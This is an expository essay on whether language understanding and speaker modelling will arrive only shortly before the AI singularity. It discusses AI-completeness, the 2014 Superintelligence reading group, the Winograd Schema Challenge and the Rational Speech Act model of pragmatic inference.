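# Whether some AI abilities will appear only shortly before the singularity

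## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to acquire certain abilities only shortly before the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI improves so fast, largely through its own work, that people can no longer forecast what will happen. Understanding language is a natural candidate for such an ability. Part of it is speaker modelling, which means inferring from an utterance and its context what the speaker believes, wants and means to convey. Researchers can now test this in language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large collections of it. The expectation is rather hard to state precisely because it depends on several events that may lie close together or decades apart.

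### Human-level AI, transformative AI, the singularity and takeoff

Human-level AI is an AI that can do nearly every intellectual task about as well as a capable human. This definition leaves some details open. In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, notes for readers of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace (2014) asked whether the machine may do the work at any price or must do it at the price of a human worker, and which humans it has to match. She also pointed out that mental skills are uneven, so a machine at least as good as a person at all of them will in practice be far better at many. She cautioned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine strictly meets the definition.

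Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A system could meet this standard and still be unable to do some things that any child can do. SteveG, a commenter on Grace's notes, likewise thought that danger could come from systems "quite deficient in some ways, relative to people". The standard also does not give a precise date. Grace writes that the great changes in economic growth did not happen overnight, and that in a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the world is still moving into the industrial era.

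The reasoning behind the singularity goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

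Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) would not say whether human-level AI was a couple of decades or centuries away. But he thought the step from there to superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains, was "likely to be much quicker". In one scenario he described, an AI builds a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and the whole passage takes weeks or hours. He also allowed for a more gradual transition.

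What counts as "shortly before the singularity" depends on how long takeoff lasts. An ability that arrives together with human-level AI would qualify if takeoff lasts weeks, but not if it lasts twenty years.

### Order, interval and shape

Stated exactly, the claim is that machines will not show ability X until shortly before the singularity. If this is true of an ability, it is a late ability. The claim combines forecasts about order (X comes after most other abilities), interval (little time remains once X appears) and shape (X appears without weaker forms before it).

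Let t(X) be the date when a machine first does X adequately, and let S be the date when the singularity begins. The order claim is that t(X) is later than t(Y) for most other abilities Y. The interval claim is that S − t(X) is small. The shape claim is that machine performance at X stays near zero until just before t(X).

None of the parts follows from the other two. Suppose that the singularity begins in December 2060 and that researchers track fifty abilities. The histories below are invented for illustration.

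| Ability | History | Order | Interval | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting irony | Absent until 2050, then suddenly adequate; the last of the fifty to arrive | holds | fails | holds |
| Settling a family quarrel | Improves a little every year from 2020, adequate in mid-2060; the last of the fifty to arrive | holds | holds | fails |
| Repairing an unfamiliar engine | Absent until January 2060, then suddenly adequate; forty other abilities follow within months | fails | holds | holds |

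The case of irony may look odd, since machines in that story can do everything on the list ten years before the singularity. Grace's question about price suggests one possible explanation. Machines might match people at every task in 2050 but cost far too much to run in large numbers until the late 2050s. In the case of the family quarrel, the ability grows visibly for forty years and passes the bar only late. The case of the engine shows that an ability can arrive before most others and still arrive late, if most of the abilities come in a final rush.

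Evidence for one part of the claim is therefore often not evidence for the others. Showing that X is very hard supports the part about order at most. A sudden jump in test scores is relevant to the shape of progress but not to its timing.

The claim also needs two numbers that its usual wording lacks: how long "shortly" is, and how well a machine must do X to count as having the ability. A year may be enough time for a company to sell a product but far too little for a government to write a law. If the machine must do X perfectly, almost any ability will appear late, including abilities whose imperfect versions people have used for decades.

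If "human-level AI" means a machine that matches people at every mental skill, then the last skill it masters arrives with human-level AI by definition. If a fast takeoff follows, that skill also appears only shortly before the singularity. This is close to a truism, and the claim becomes a forecast only when someone names the ability in advance.

X may also appear only after transformative AI, which need not resemble a human mind and so could arrive without X. The lead time of an ability is the time between its first appearance and the arrival of transformative AI, so in this case X's lead time would be negative. Anyone who waited for X before taking the prospect of transformative AI seriously would have waited too long.

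### The 2014 reading group

The claim's wording comes from an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in the United States in September 2014. That month Grace began a reading group on the book for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The group met in the comments of LessWrong, a discussion forum. In her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, she proposed covering about half a chapter a week and welcomed both newcomers and people who knew the subject. The group went on to cover 29 weekly topics.

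The first week covered the opening eighteen pages and drew 233 comments. One of Grace's questions was about AI-completeness. A task is AI-complete if a machine could do it only once its makers had solved the whole problem of human-level AI. The book says that common sense and natural language understanding are suspected to be AI-complete, and Grace asked whether participants agreed and why.

A participant with the user name devi gave a mostly sceptical reply, complaining that people called such problems equivalent without ever describing how to turn a machine with perfect command of language into one that proves theorems. The forecast came in passing, when devi divided the hard problems into two classes and wrote that nobody should expect to see either solved "without an imminent singularity". In the same comment, devi doubted that perfect machine translation would come before human-level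 AI and warned that "we could be very mistaken about what is actually hard".

This is a weak source for the claim. It is a side remark by a pseudonymous commenter, devi, who gave no argument about timing and no figure for "imminent". The remark asserts a short interval and implies a late place in the order. Devi took no position on shape, and the words "solved" and "perfect" set the bar so high that tolerable translation programs could have existed for decades without counting against the forecast. The remark is useful because it states in one sentence a thought that the surrounding discussion made natural.

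The claim seemed natural in that discussion because of the pattern AI had shown up to then. Grace's summary of the book notes that tasks people find intellectually demanding, such as board games, had turned out to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as identifying objects, had turned out to be hard. She quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do nearly everything that requires thinking but had failed at most of what people and animals do without thinking. A reader who extended this pattern would expect conversation and common sense to be among the last abilities AI acquired. Much earlier, Good had also treated meaning as important. Three of the ten sections in his paper have the word "meaning" in their titles, and he considered the physical embodiment of meaning part of the problem of designing an ultraintelligent machine. This supports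 the view that machines would have to handle meaning before they could be ultraintelligent, but it doesn't indicate how long before.

The pattern was weaker evidence than it seemed. One participant objected that machines were not taking over mathematical research or programming either, though both consist largely of deliberate thought. Another recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore," a remark the book also quotes. If he was right, people stop counting an ability as AI once machines have it, so the abilities they still count will always look deep.

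A participant in the same thread recommended the board game Arimaa as a test case for AI, and judged that programs were nowhere close to the best human players. Its inventor meant the game to be intuitive for people and difficult for computers. Someone later added a link to a news item from April 2015, seven months after the discussion opened, which reported that a program had beaten the best human players. A board game is much narrower than a conversation, so this does little to show that AI would master language as quickly, but it suggests caution about anyone's sense of which tasks AI will master last.

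The participants disagreed more openly about the interval. Bostrom's book compares progress in AI to a train that might not pause, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". One reader found little justification for this near the passage, but noted that the book returns to the topic in its fourth chapter. Another, NxGenSentience, asked why engineers could not make the train stop, and suggested building the first human-level machines with fixed-circuit chips and no radio link, and keeping the replacement power cells locked up. The machines would then stay at the human level while people learned how they behaved.

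A participant called leplen answered that whoever reaches Humanville probably knows enough to keep going. Another reply said that economic and military competition would reward those who kept going, and that only some form of global coordination could restrain it. An ability that arrived with human-level AI could precede the singularity by many years if NxGenSentience's plan worked, but the gap could be very short if leplen was right. Studying the ability alone could not determine the length of the gap, because it depends partly on what people decide to do.

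### Why the timing matters

If the claim is true of some ability, anyone who treats that ability as a warning sign will get the warning late. For instance, a laboratory that planned to tighten its precautions when machines began to understand what people mean would have little time left to do so.

Developers would also have to wait longer to use the ability as a tool, and for speaker modelling this may be the more serious loss. In the 2014 thread, leplen observed that computers usually escaped his control by doing exactly what he had ordered, which was often different from what he wanted. A machine that could infer the intention behind an order would ease that problem. The reading group later spent part of a week on this idea, under the label "do what I mean". If speaker modelling is a late ability, developers must build nearly every earlier system without it, and they get it when they have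 the least time to check whether they can trust it.

How much that matters depends on how far research can get before its subject exists. Bostrom opens his book with a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as a helper before they know how to tame one. The participant John_Maxwell thought the sparrows would learn little about controlling owls without a young owl to experiment on. Another, lukeprog, replied that people did research on quantum computing without quantum computers, and that Alan Turing had learned a lot about computers before any existed.

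Both could be right about different parts of the work. Theory can begin early, but a developer who wants to know how a machine misreads instructions needs one that can already read them, even if poorly. For that purpose, how gradually the ability develops matters as much as when it arrives. If weak forms appear years before the adequate one, developers can experiment on those even when the adequate one comes late.

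## AI-completeness: whether solving one hard task means solving them all

Understanding language might come late because it may be AI-complete, meaning that nobody can build a machine that understands what people say without also solving human-level AI. If so, the two must arrive more or less together. The term sounds authoritative because it is modelled on one from a branch of computer science in which people can prove statements of this kind.

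### Reduction and NP-completeness

A reduction is a method for rewriting every instance of problem A as an instance of problem B, so that anyone who can solve B can also solve A. For example, a school may want to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. We can represent each exam as a dot and join two dots with a line whenever some pupil takes both exams. A workable timetable exists exactly when we can colour the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A program that finds such colourings can therefore also plan the exams, with each colour representing a time slot.

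Computer scientists apply this idea to NP, a large class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it takes to find one. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Colouring dots with three colours is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

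Proofs like this are possible because each problem is defined exactly and rewriting one as another takes little work. If rewriting an exam-timetabling problem as a colouring puzzle were as hard as solving it, the reduction would be useless.

### The analogy and the attempts to make it exact

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) quotes an early definition of "AI-complete" from the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The term describes problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence and which are, "in other words, just too hard". The glossary's examples are seeing, and understanding and speaking a language, as well as a human does. The evidence was that every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence these problems seemed to need.

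AI-completeness is modeled on NP-completeness but is a looser idea. A solution to one NP-complete problem can be used to solve the others. According to the glossary, solving an AI-complete problem requires human-level intelligence, but it gives no method for using one solution to solve the rest.

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult human would in all likelihood already have an AI that could do everything else people can do, or be a very short step away from one. He doesn't say how many months or years that step would take. The step also leads only to human-level AI, so the conclusion that this language ability will appear only shortly before the singularity depends on a fast takeoff.

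McCarthy thought the notion worthwhile but conceded that nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. In *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, McCarthy (2007) proposed his own candidate: deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, that is, true however one interprets its terms. First-order logic is a formal language that can express most of mathematics. A machine that could decide validity, and could also produce the objects whose existence a sentence asserts, could solve any problem expressible in that language. McCarthy acknowledged that no algorithm can decide validity in every case. His candidate is therefore harder than anything people can do. Someone else would also have to translate each problem into logic, which for most practical problems may be the greater part of the work.

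*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposes a model of computation that includes a human. In Yampolskiy's account, a program can ask a person questions, and the person answers each in a single step. More realistic versions allow for a person who takes time, who is right only with some probability, or who works better for a reward. Researchers can then classify a problem by how the effort is divided between the person and the machine, which would let them measure progress in AI as the human share shrinks. But a large human share doesn't by itself show that automating the task would automate any other.

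Yampolskiy offered a proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. He defined a function, HumanBest, that takes a string of text and returns whatever all human minds together could return. An AI problem is any problem that HumanBest can solve, and it is AI-complete if a polynomial-time procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a human. The judge can present the input of any AI problem as a question and treat the problem's output as the expected reply. This conversion takes almost no computation, so the test is AI-complete by his definition. Question answering is then AI-complete too, provided that questions can refer back to earlier ones, because a program that could consult a perfect question-answerer could pass the test.

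The proof is short because a test in which the judge may ask anything already contains every task that can be put as a question. A machine that gives the right reply to every possible question therefore has human-level AI, at least for tasks that consist of text. But the proof switches between two standards. To pass for human, a machine has to answer like a person, and most people asked to prove a difficult theorem will reply that they can't, whereas HumanBest would prove it. A machine could therefore pass for an ordinary person and still be unable to solve most of the problems in Yampolskiy's class.

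Yampolskiy's method is more useful than his theorem because we can apply it to any task by asking how much of the rest of AI we could express as a single instance of that task. Almost any problem can be expressed as a question to answer. He listed natural language understanding and machine translation among the strong candidates for AI-completeness that still lacked a proof.

### The argument from language

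The case for language has therefore rested on an informal argument. Yampolskiy quotes a compact version from Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992), which holds that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge, and that a complete language system will therefore be a complete intelligent system. Written out in full, the argument has a middle step that Shapiro's version omits:

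1. Understanding open-ended language requires human knowledge and reasoning on every subject, since people talk about every subject.
2. A system with this knowledge and reasoning could do any task that someone can put into words.
3. Language understanding therefore arrives together with human-level AI.

The idea that understanding requires knowledge has good support. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a children's book in which Mama sits down beside Sarah, and then: "Gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep." Grammar alone does not settle who strokes whose hair, but readers can tell because they know what parents do when children cry.

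Engineers may not have to supply the knowledge before a machine can learn the language. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) proposes starting with language, because people have written down a very large part of what they know, from mathematical treatises to cookery books, and a system that mastered language would gain access to most of it. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently powerful learning system exposed to language learns a compressed model of the world, including many of the concepts and causal relations that people think with. If this is right, a machine can pick up knowledge while learning language, and its makers don't need to have solved the rest of AI beforehand.

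Requiring knowledge of "every subject" is also too strict. People understand one another even though no single person has that knowledge. Someone can follow a conversation about a leaking boiler without knowing how to repair it. An advocate of AI-completeness could insist that real understanding means matching competent speakers on everything they know and can work out. One participant in the 2014 thread accepted that version but called it rather trivial, because it defines understanding to include the other mental abilities.

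### Knowing how to do a task and doing it

The step from knowledge to action has some appeal if we think of language as a way of operating a computer. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine that people could program in ordinary language. Yampolskiy makes the related point that anyone with access to a perfect programmer could order a program for any task, including a program that replies to the judge in a Turing test.

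But people can understand an order without being able to carry it out. Most adults could explain what "write a program to pass the Turing test" means, though when Yampolskiy wrote, nobody knew whether any human could write such a program. He therefore left programming outside his class of AI problems and called it AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems.

A machine that knows how to do every part of a job may also fail because the job is long. Suppose it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, which would look close to perfect on a test of single questions. If a job has 200 steps, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the machine has about a 13 percent chance (0.99^200) of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance rises to about 82 percent. A machine that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better, but noticing mistakes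 is a separate skill, and a machine can explain a task well without having it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) adds that even an ideal, fully general learning algorithm would only make it possible to learn any particular skill. Learning each skill would still take time, information and computing resources, and no system has enough of these to learn everything. A system could therefore understand descriptions of far more tasks than it had learned to do. The argument from language gives no reason to think this gap would close quickly.

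### The missing reduction and two classes of problem

Even if both premises were roughly true, they would not amount to a reduction, and devi complained in 2014 that nobody had supplied one. The arguments devi had seen amounted to saying that a problem is very hard, AI in general is very hard, and therefore the two must be the same. One formal definition also relies on perceived difficulty. Yampolskiy reports that in 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues counted an AI problem as hard if no current program solved it and the AI community agreed that a solution was hard to find, which, he remarks, makes hardness a matter of consensus.

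Even a perfect English-to-French translator could not be used to prove a theorem. Given the theorem, it would return the theorem in French, and given a request for a proof, it would return the request in French. Its output has to mean the same thing as its input, so users never get a proof they didn't already have. The translator may contain knowledge that would help with the proof, but an engineer would have to extract that knowledge and build a different system with it. A question-answering system could return a proof, because its output doesn't have to mean the same thing as its input.

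devi did suggest how the gap might be bridged, by teaching a machine with perfect comprehension the way people teach a child, in ordinary language. This could work, but it assumes that the machine can learn new skills from instruction, which is a large part of what a reduction would have to establish.

The first of devi's two classes of hard problems contains those that human programmers will probably not solve before someone creates superintelligence. The second contains those whose solutions people could fairly easily turn into a solution to the general problem. devi doubted that anyone could convert perfect translation into general AI, so translation belonged in the first class.

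Problems in either class would be solved late, so devi thought the classes looked alike to a forecaster. They differ when someone solves a problem unexpectedly early. If the problem was merely hard, people learn that they misjudged its difficulty, and they have little reason to expect anything else to follow. If the solution can be converted into general AI, they should expect general AI soon. Because the label "AI-complete" covers both classes, a forecaster who uses an ability as a warning sign needs to know which class it belongs to.

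### Chess

Chess programs now beat every human player but cannot do anything else, such as diagnose an illness. The argument that solving one hard task means solving them all therefore fails for chess. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence because good human players plan, calculate and judge. People may use general intelligence to play well, but a program can play well without it.

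Yampolskiy's question about packing gives the right answer for chess. A starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information, so other problems can't be posed as chess problems. He wrote this after machines had won at chess, which makes it less impressive as a prediction, but anyone could have applied the same check fifty years earlier because the size of the board was known. The check is better for ruling tasks out than for ruling them in, since a task can have room for every problem in AI and still have instances that a machine can handle by a shortcut.

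### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge was designed as a language task without shortcuts. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the model example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Only one word changes, so to work out who "they" are, a reader seems to need some knowledge of why councils refuse permits.

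The test-taker sees one sentence chosen at random from each pair and must identify what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50 percent. So does always picking the nearest noun, because that rule is right for only one sentence in each pair. People score around 95 percent. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

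Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop the challenge, write that they knew its sentences covered only a small part of common sense. But they expected that a system able to reason with that part would know even more and have a way to acquire the rest. This is the argument from language applied to pronouns, and for several years the results were consistent with it. The only competition, in 2016, drew six systems, and the best scored 58 percent on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection to 2018, at 57.1 percent. In May 2019 Kocijan's own system reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another group reached 90.1 percent.

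Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email to Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's developers, that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques but no progress on understanding. That April the computer scientist Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could very likely work out a solution. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. He and his colleagues concede that the critics were right, and that solving these sentences is no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence.

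It is harder to say how the systems succeeded. According to a study that Kocijan and colleagues cite, 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rule and could be solved by association. A program that got all of these right and guessed the rest would average about 57 percent, so this flaw alone falls far short of explaining a score of 90 percent. Another group blamed lax scoring, other clues left in the sentences, and knowledge the models had picked up from their huge training texts. When the group corrected for these, existing models scored significantly lower. Models that picked the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice.

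Perhaps the task never needed common sense, or perhaps the models had absorbed some common sense from text and lacked the rest. Either possibility weakens the argument from language, because either the experts were wrong about what understanding such sentences requires, or a model can acquire some common sense without immediately acquiring the rest. Three years later, Kocijan and colleagues still counted common sense among the major unsolved problems of AI and complained that language models often gave nonsensical answers. Their judgement concerned the models of 2022, so it is poor evidence about later ones, but it shows that success on the challenge had not brought human-level AI.

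### Machine translation

Translators routinely have to solve Winograd's kind of problem. One of Levesque's best-known examples is a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, or too small. The French word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine, so a translator has to decide which one "it" refers to before choosing a pronoun. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* gives a broader reason to think that translation requires general intelligence. To match a human translator, a machine must read and write both languages, follow the author's reasoning, know the subject and reproduce the author's intention, all at once.

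In devi's forecast, perfect machine translation would not come before general AI. How to grade this forecast depends almost entirely on the word "perfect". Human translators make mistakes, so a machine that made none would translate better than humans and would probably come after human-level AI anyway. Taken literally, the forecast still stands, but it deserves little credit because it was never likely to be wrong.

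devi's claim would have failed if it had asked for less than perfection. Drexler lists translation first among the services that dominated the use of AI in 2019, and hardly anyone thinks that human-level AI existed then. People who took "AI-complete" to mean that machines would make no progress with language until they had general intelligence were therefore wrong by 2019 at the latest.

The interesting standard lies between these. Another participant in the 2014 thread took "perfect" to mean that nobody could tell the program's work from a competent native speaker's, and thought that programs might reach this standard by finding patterns in a massive collection of translations, without understanding any of them. By April 2024 an editor had tagged the discussion of AI-complete problems in the Wikipedia article, on the ground that language models had arguably solved most of them. One editor's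 hedged opinion is weak evidence that translation in particular had reached the standard. Settling the question would take blind comparisons with professional translators that include difficult texts and languages with few written sources, because an average over easy news stories could hide failures in the cases that require knowledge or tact. After the Winograd challenge, it would be rash to accept weaker evidence. The forecast that machines would not translate as well as professionals before human-level AI arrives therefore looks weaker than it did in 2014, but the question is still open.

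### Drexler's services

The usual vocabulary makes it hard to describe a machine that translates superbly but does little else well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and then criticizes the standard scale, which runs from narrow AI (limited to a small range of tasks) through artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level across many domains) to superintelligence. A task that requires very broad knowledge seems to belong with general intelligence on this scale, even if the machine performs only that task.

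Drexler rejects that inference, using translation as his main example. He agrees that a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, philosophy, history, chemistry and engineering, and he is willing to imagine one with superintelligent knowledge of the world. But he denies that such knowledge would make it a general agent, because translation is a bounded task that takes in one text and produces another. Training a system for quality and efficiency on this task pushes it to use its computing power only for translation.

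In Drexler's picture, broad competence comes from many services that each perform their own task, including one that develops new services. General intelligence belongs to the whole collection, so language understanding can arrive well before the collection is complete, and Drexler expects it to. He advises people who think about advanced AI to assume that developers will already have effective language understanding and will use it to define tasks and give feedback. On this view, language understanding comes early because it helps developers build later abilities.

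Language models fit this picture only in part. The same model can translate, answer questions and write programs, so training on text has produced a good deal of broad competence in a single system. This is closer to what believers in AI-completeness expected. Drexler's definition of services partly meets this objection, because it specifies what they do and leaves open how engineers build them, so one model may provide several. He also calls it an open question how many tasks are as neatly bounded as translation. Negotiating a contract over several months, for example, has no single input and output, and its end depends on what other people do.

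Even on Drexler's view, language understanding could arrive early and the remaining abilities could follow soon after. Services can accumulate quickly once some of them automate AI research, and Drexler writes that systems with broad portfolios of abilities, possibly including autonomous planning and action, could emerge relatively rapidly. The length of the wait would depend on how fast AI research became automatic.

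## Speaker modelling: what it is and how it comes in degrees

Speaker modelling is the ability to infer what someone has in mind from her words. It is narrower than "language understanding", which is too broad for a forecaster to put a date on. Psychologists have a mathematical model of this inference, in which a listener can be slightly good at it, fairly good or very good. This matters for any forecast that treats the ability as something a machine either has or lacks.

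### What counts as speaker modelling

Understanding a sentence literally takes only vocabulary and grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". Literally, this means only that no court has convicted him so far. Many hearers will also conclude that the speaker thinks he has committed a crime and will probably be convicted. To infer this, they have to ask why anyone would choose those words.

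People can decode a sentence without taking this further step. *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) describes experiments in which people judged whether sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" were true. All elephants are mammals, so the sentence is literally true, but anyone who takes "some" to convey "not all" will call it false. People who answered "true" had apparently understood the words without inferring what a speaker would mean by them.

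Old stories about wishes show what happens when a listener only decodes the speaker's words. *AIs as Modern Genies* gives the example of Tithonus, who received immortality but not youth, and withered without being able to die. A listener who had thought about what he wanted would have known that it included youth.

Theory of mind is broader than speaker modelling. It is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. If you see a neighbour patting his pockets at his front door and conclude that he has lost his keys, you are using theory of mind, though nobody has spoken. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, ask whether understanding language is a special case of theory of mind. Even if this is true of people, a machine that learned mostly from text might interpret speech well but silent behaviour badly.

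Speaker modelling concerns what a speaker is trying to convey, so guessing a writer's age from her slang, or her job from her jargon, doesn't count either. Such guesses can still help with interpretation, since "he's crashing" means something different from a nurse than from a driving instructor. Recognising a voice is even less related, although engineers who build voice-recognition systems also call their work "speaker modelling".

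### Grice's account

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how hearers get from words to intentions. He distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and he explained what the speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions. Suppose an oncoming driver flashes her lights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because you recognise her intention.

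Grice used the story of Herod and Salome to show why he needed the last condition. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intended her to believe that John was dead and to recognize that he intended this. But she could see the head for herself, so her reason for believing that John was dead did not depend on Herod's intention. Grice concluded that Herod had not *meant* that John was dead, though he had let her know.

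Grice proposed that hearers in a conversation assume the speaker is cooperating. They expect her to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. If one person says he is low on petrol and another replies that there is a station around the corner, he infers that she thinks it is open, because her reply would be irrelevant if it were closed. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. A speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself, for example by adding that she doesn't know whether the station is open.

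Grice described reasoning that hearers could do in principle, even if they don't do it in fact. Readers understand most sentences at once, without noticing any reasoning, so a machine need not go through Grice's steps to reach the right interpretation. Philosophers disagree about how much interpretation depends on reasoning about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that rules of language govern most of what Grice explained through intentions, while François Recanati argues that reasoning in context plays an even larger part than most people recognise. If Lepore and Stone are right, a machine could pick up much of speaker modelling by learning the language well.

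### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's principles predict the direction of an inference but not its strength, as Goodman and Frank point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016). The two psychologists had already proposed a remedy. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, replaced the principles with a calculation that became known as the Rational Speech Act model. It has three layers:

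- **A literal listener, L0**, knows only what words mean. On hearing an utterance u, L0 rules out every meaning m that would make u false and divides belief among the others according to how likely each was beforehand.
- **A speaker, S1**, knows which meaning she wants to convey and tends to choose words that would lead L0 to it: S1(u|m) ∝ exp(α(log L0(m|u) − cost(u))). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we scale the results until they add up to 1. The cost is the effort of saying u, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the better utterance.
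- **A pragmatic listener, L1**, hears u and works backwards to the meaning by Bayes' rule: L1(m|u) ∝ S1(u|m)P(m), where P(m) is the probability of m before anyone spoke.

In the lecture slides *Introductory Bayesian pragmatics*, Levy (2023) applies the model to "some" and "all". Suppose a teacher says, "Some of the students passed," and could mean either that some but not all passed or that all passed. The two meanings are equally likely beforehand, and the teacher can say only "some" or "all", which are equally easy to say. "Some" is literally true either way, because if all the students passed, then some did. L0 therefore gives each meaning a probability of 1/2 when it hears "some", and gives the meaning that all passed a probability of 1 when it hears "all".

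When α is 1, the speaker's preference for each word is proportional to L0's probability. If only some students passed, "all" would be false, so she always says "some". If all passed, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. "Some" is therefore three times as likely from a teacher whose class partly failed as from one whose whole class passed, so L1 gives "some but not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. For any α, this probability is (1 + 2^α)/(2 + 2^α).

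| Listener's assumption about the speaker | Chance that she says "some" when all passed | Probability of "some but not all" on hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the speaker (L0) | – | 1/2 |
| α near 0: picks any true utterance at random | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| α = 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| α = 2 | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| α = 4 | 1/17 | 17/18 |

In this model α describes the speaker, but the listener has to estimate it. If speakers choose their words carefully but the listener thinks they choose almost at random, the listener will draw a weak conclusion, which gets stronger gradually as the estimate improves. Deeper reasoning also helps gradually. If the speaker plans for L1 instead of L0, and a new listener reasons about that speaker, the probability at α = 1 rises from 3/4 to 5/6, and another round brings it to 7/8.

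The only jump is from 1/2 to 2/3, when a listener starts to model the speaker at all. A learner that modelled the speaker only some of the time would smooth out even this jump. So speaker modelling can improve continuously. The model doesn't show that machines will improve this way, since a learning system could go from a poor estimate to a good one quickly.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Each saw three shapes. Some bet on which word a speaker would use for a given shape. Others bet on which shape a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group made the same bet about a word they didn't know, which measured how much each shape stood out on its own. The model combined this measure with its predictions of which word a speaker would choose, and the results correlated at 0.99 with the average bets of people who heard a familiar word. The measure alone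 correlated at only 0.19 with those bets, so people weren't just picking the most eye-catching shape.

Part of the close fit came from easy cases, in which an answer was either the only one possible or ruled out. Without these predictions of 0 and 100 percent, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high. But the task was tiny, and the experimenters had chosen the possible meanings and words in advance.

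Suppose the teacher could also say "some but not all" with no extra effort. She would then say plain "some" as rarely when only some students passed as when all did, and L1 would be back at 1/2. The inference returns if the longer phrase takes more effort. A listener therefore has to know what else the speaker might have said and how much effort it would have taken. Goodman and Frank list how people work out these alternatives as an open question.

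Children seem to acquire this knowledge piece by piece. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, most five-year-olds accepted the statement that some of the horses had jumped over a fence when all three had, although "some" usually implies "not all". Yet three-year-olds show signs of making the same sort of inference when the alternatives are simple objects in front of them. One explanation is that young children can already do the reasoning but haven't learned which words a speaker could have used instead of "some". If so, at least in people, the ability is present in a weak form years before it is adequate.

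### Harder cases

In the teacher example, the listener knows that the speaker is honest and well informed and could mean only a few things. In other conversations, the listener needs to know more about the world and the speaker.

The indirect request "Could you close the door?" is phrased as a question, but people normally respond by closing the door. A machine could learn this request as a fixed phrase. To recognise "It's freezing in here" as a guest's request to close the window, the host has to know that an open window lets in cold air, that guests prefer to be warm, and that they often avoid giving orders.

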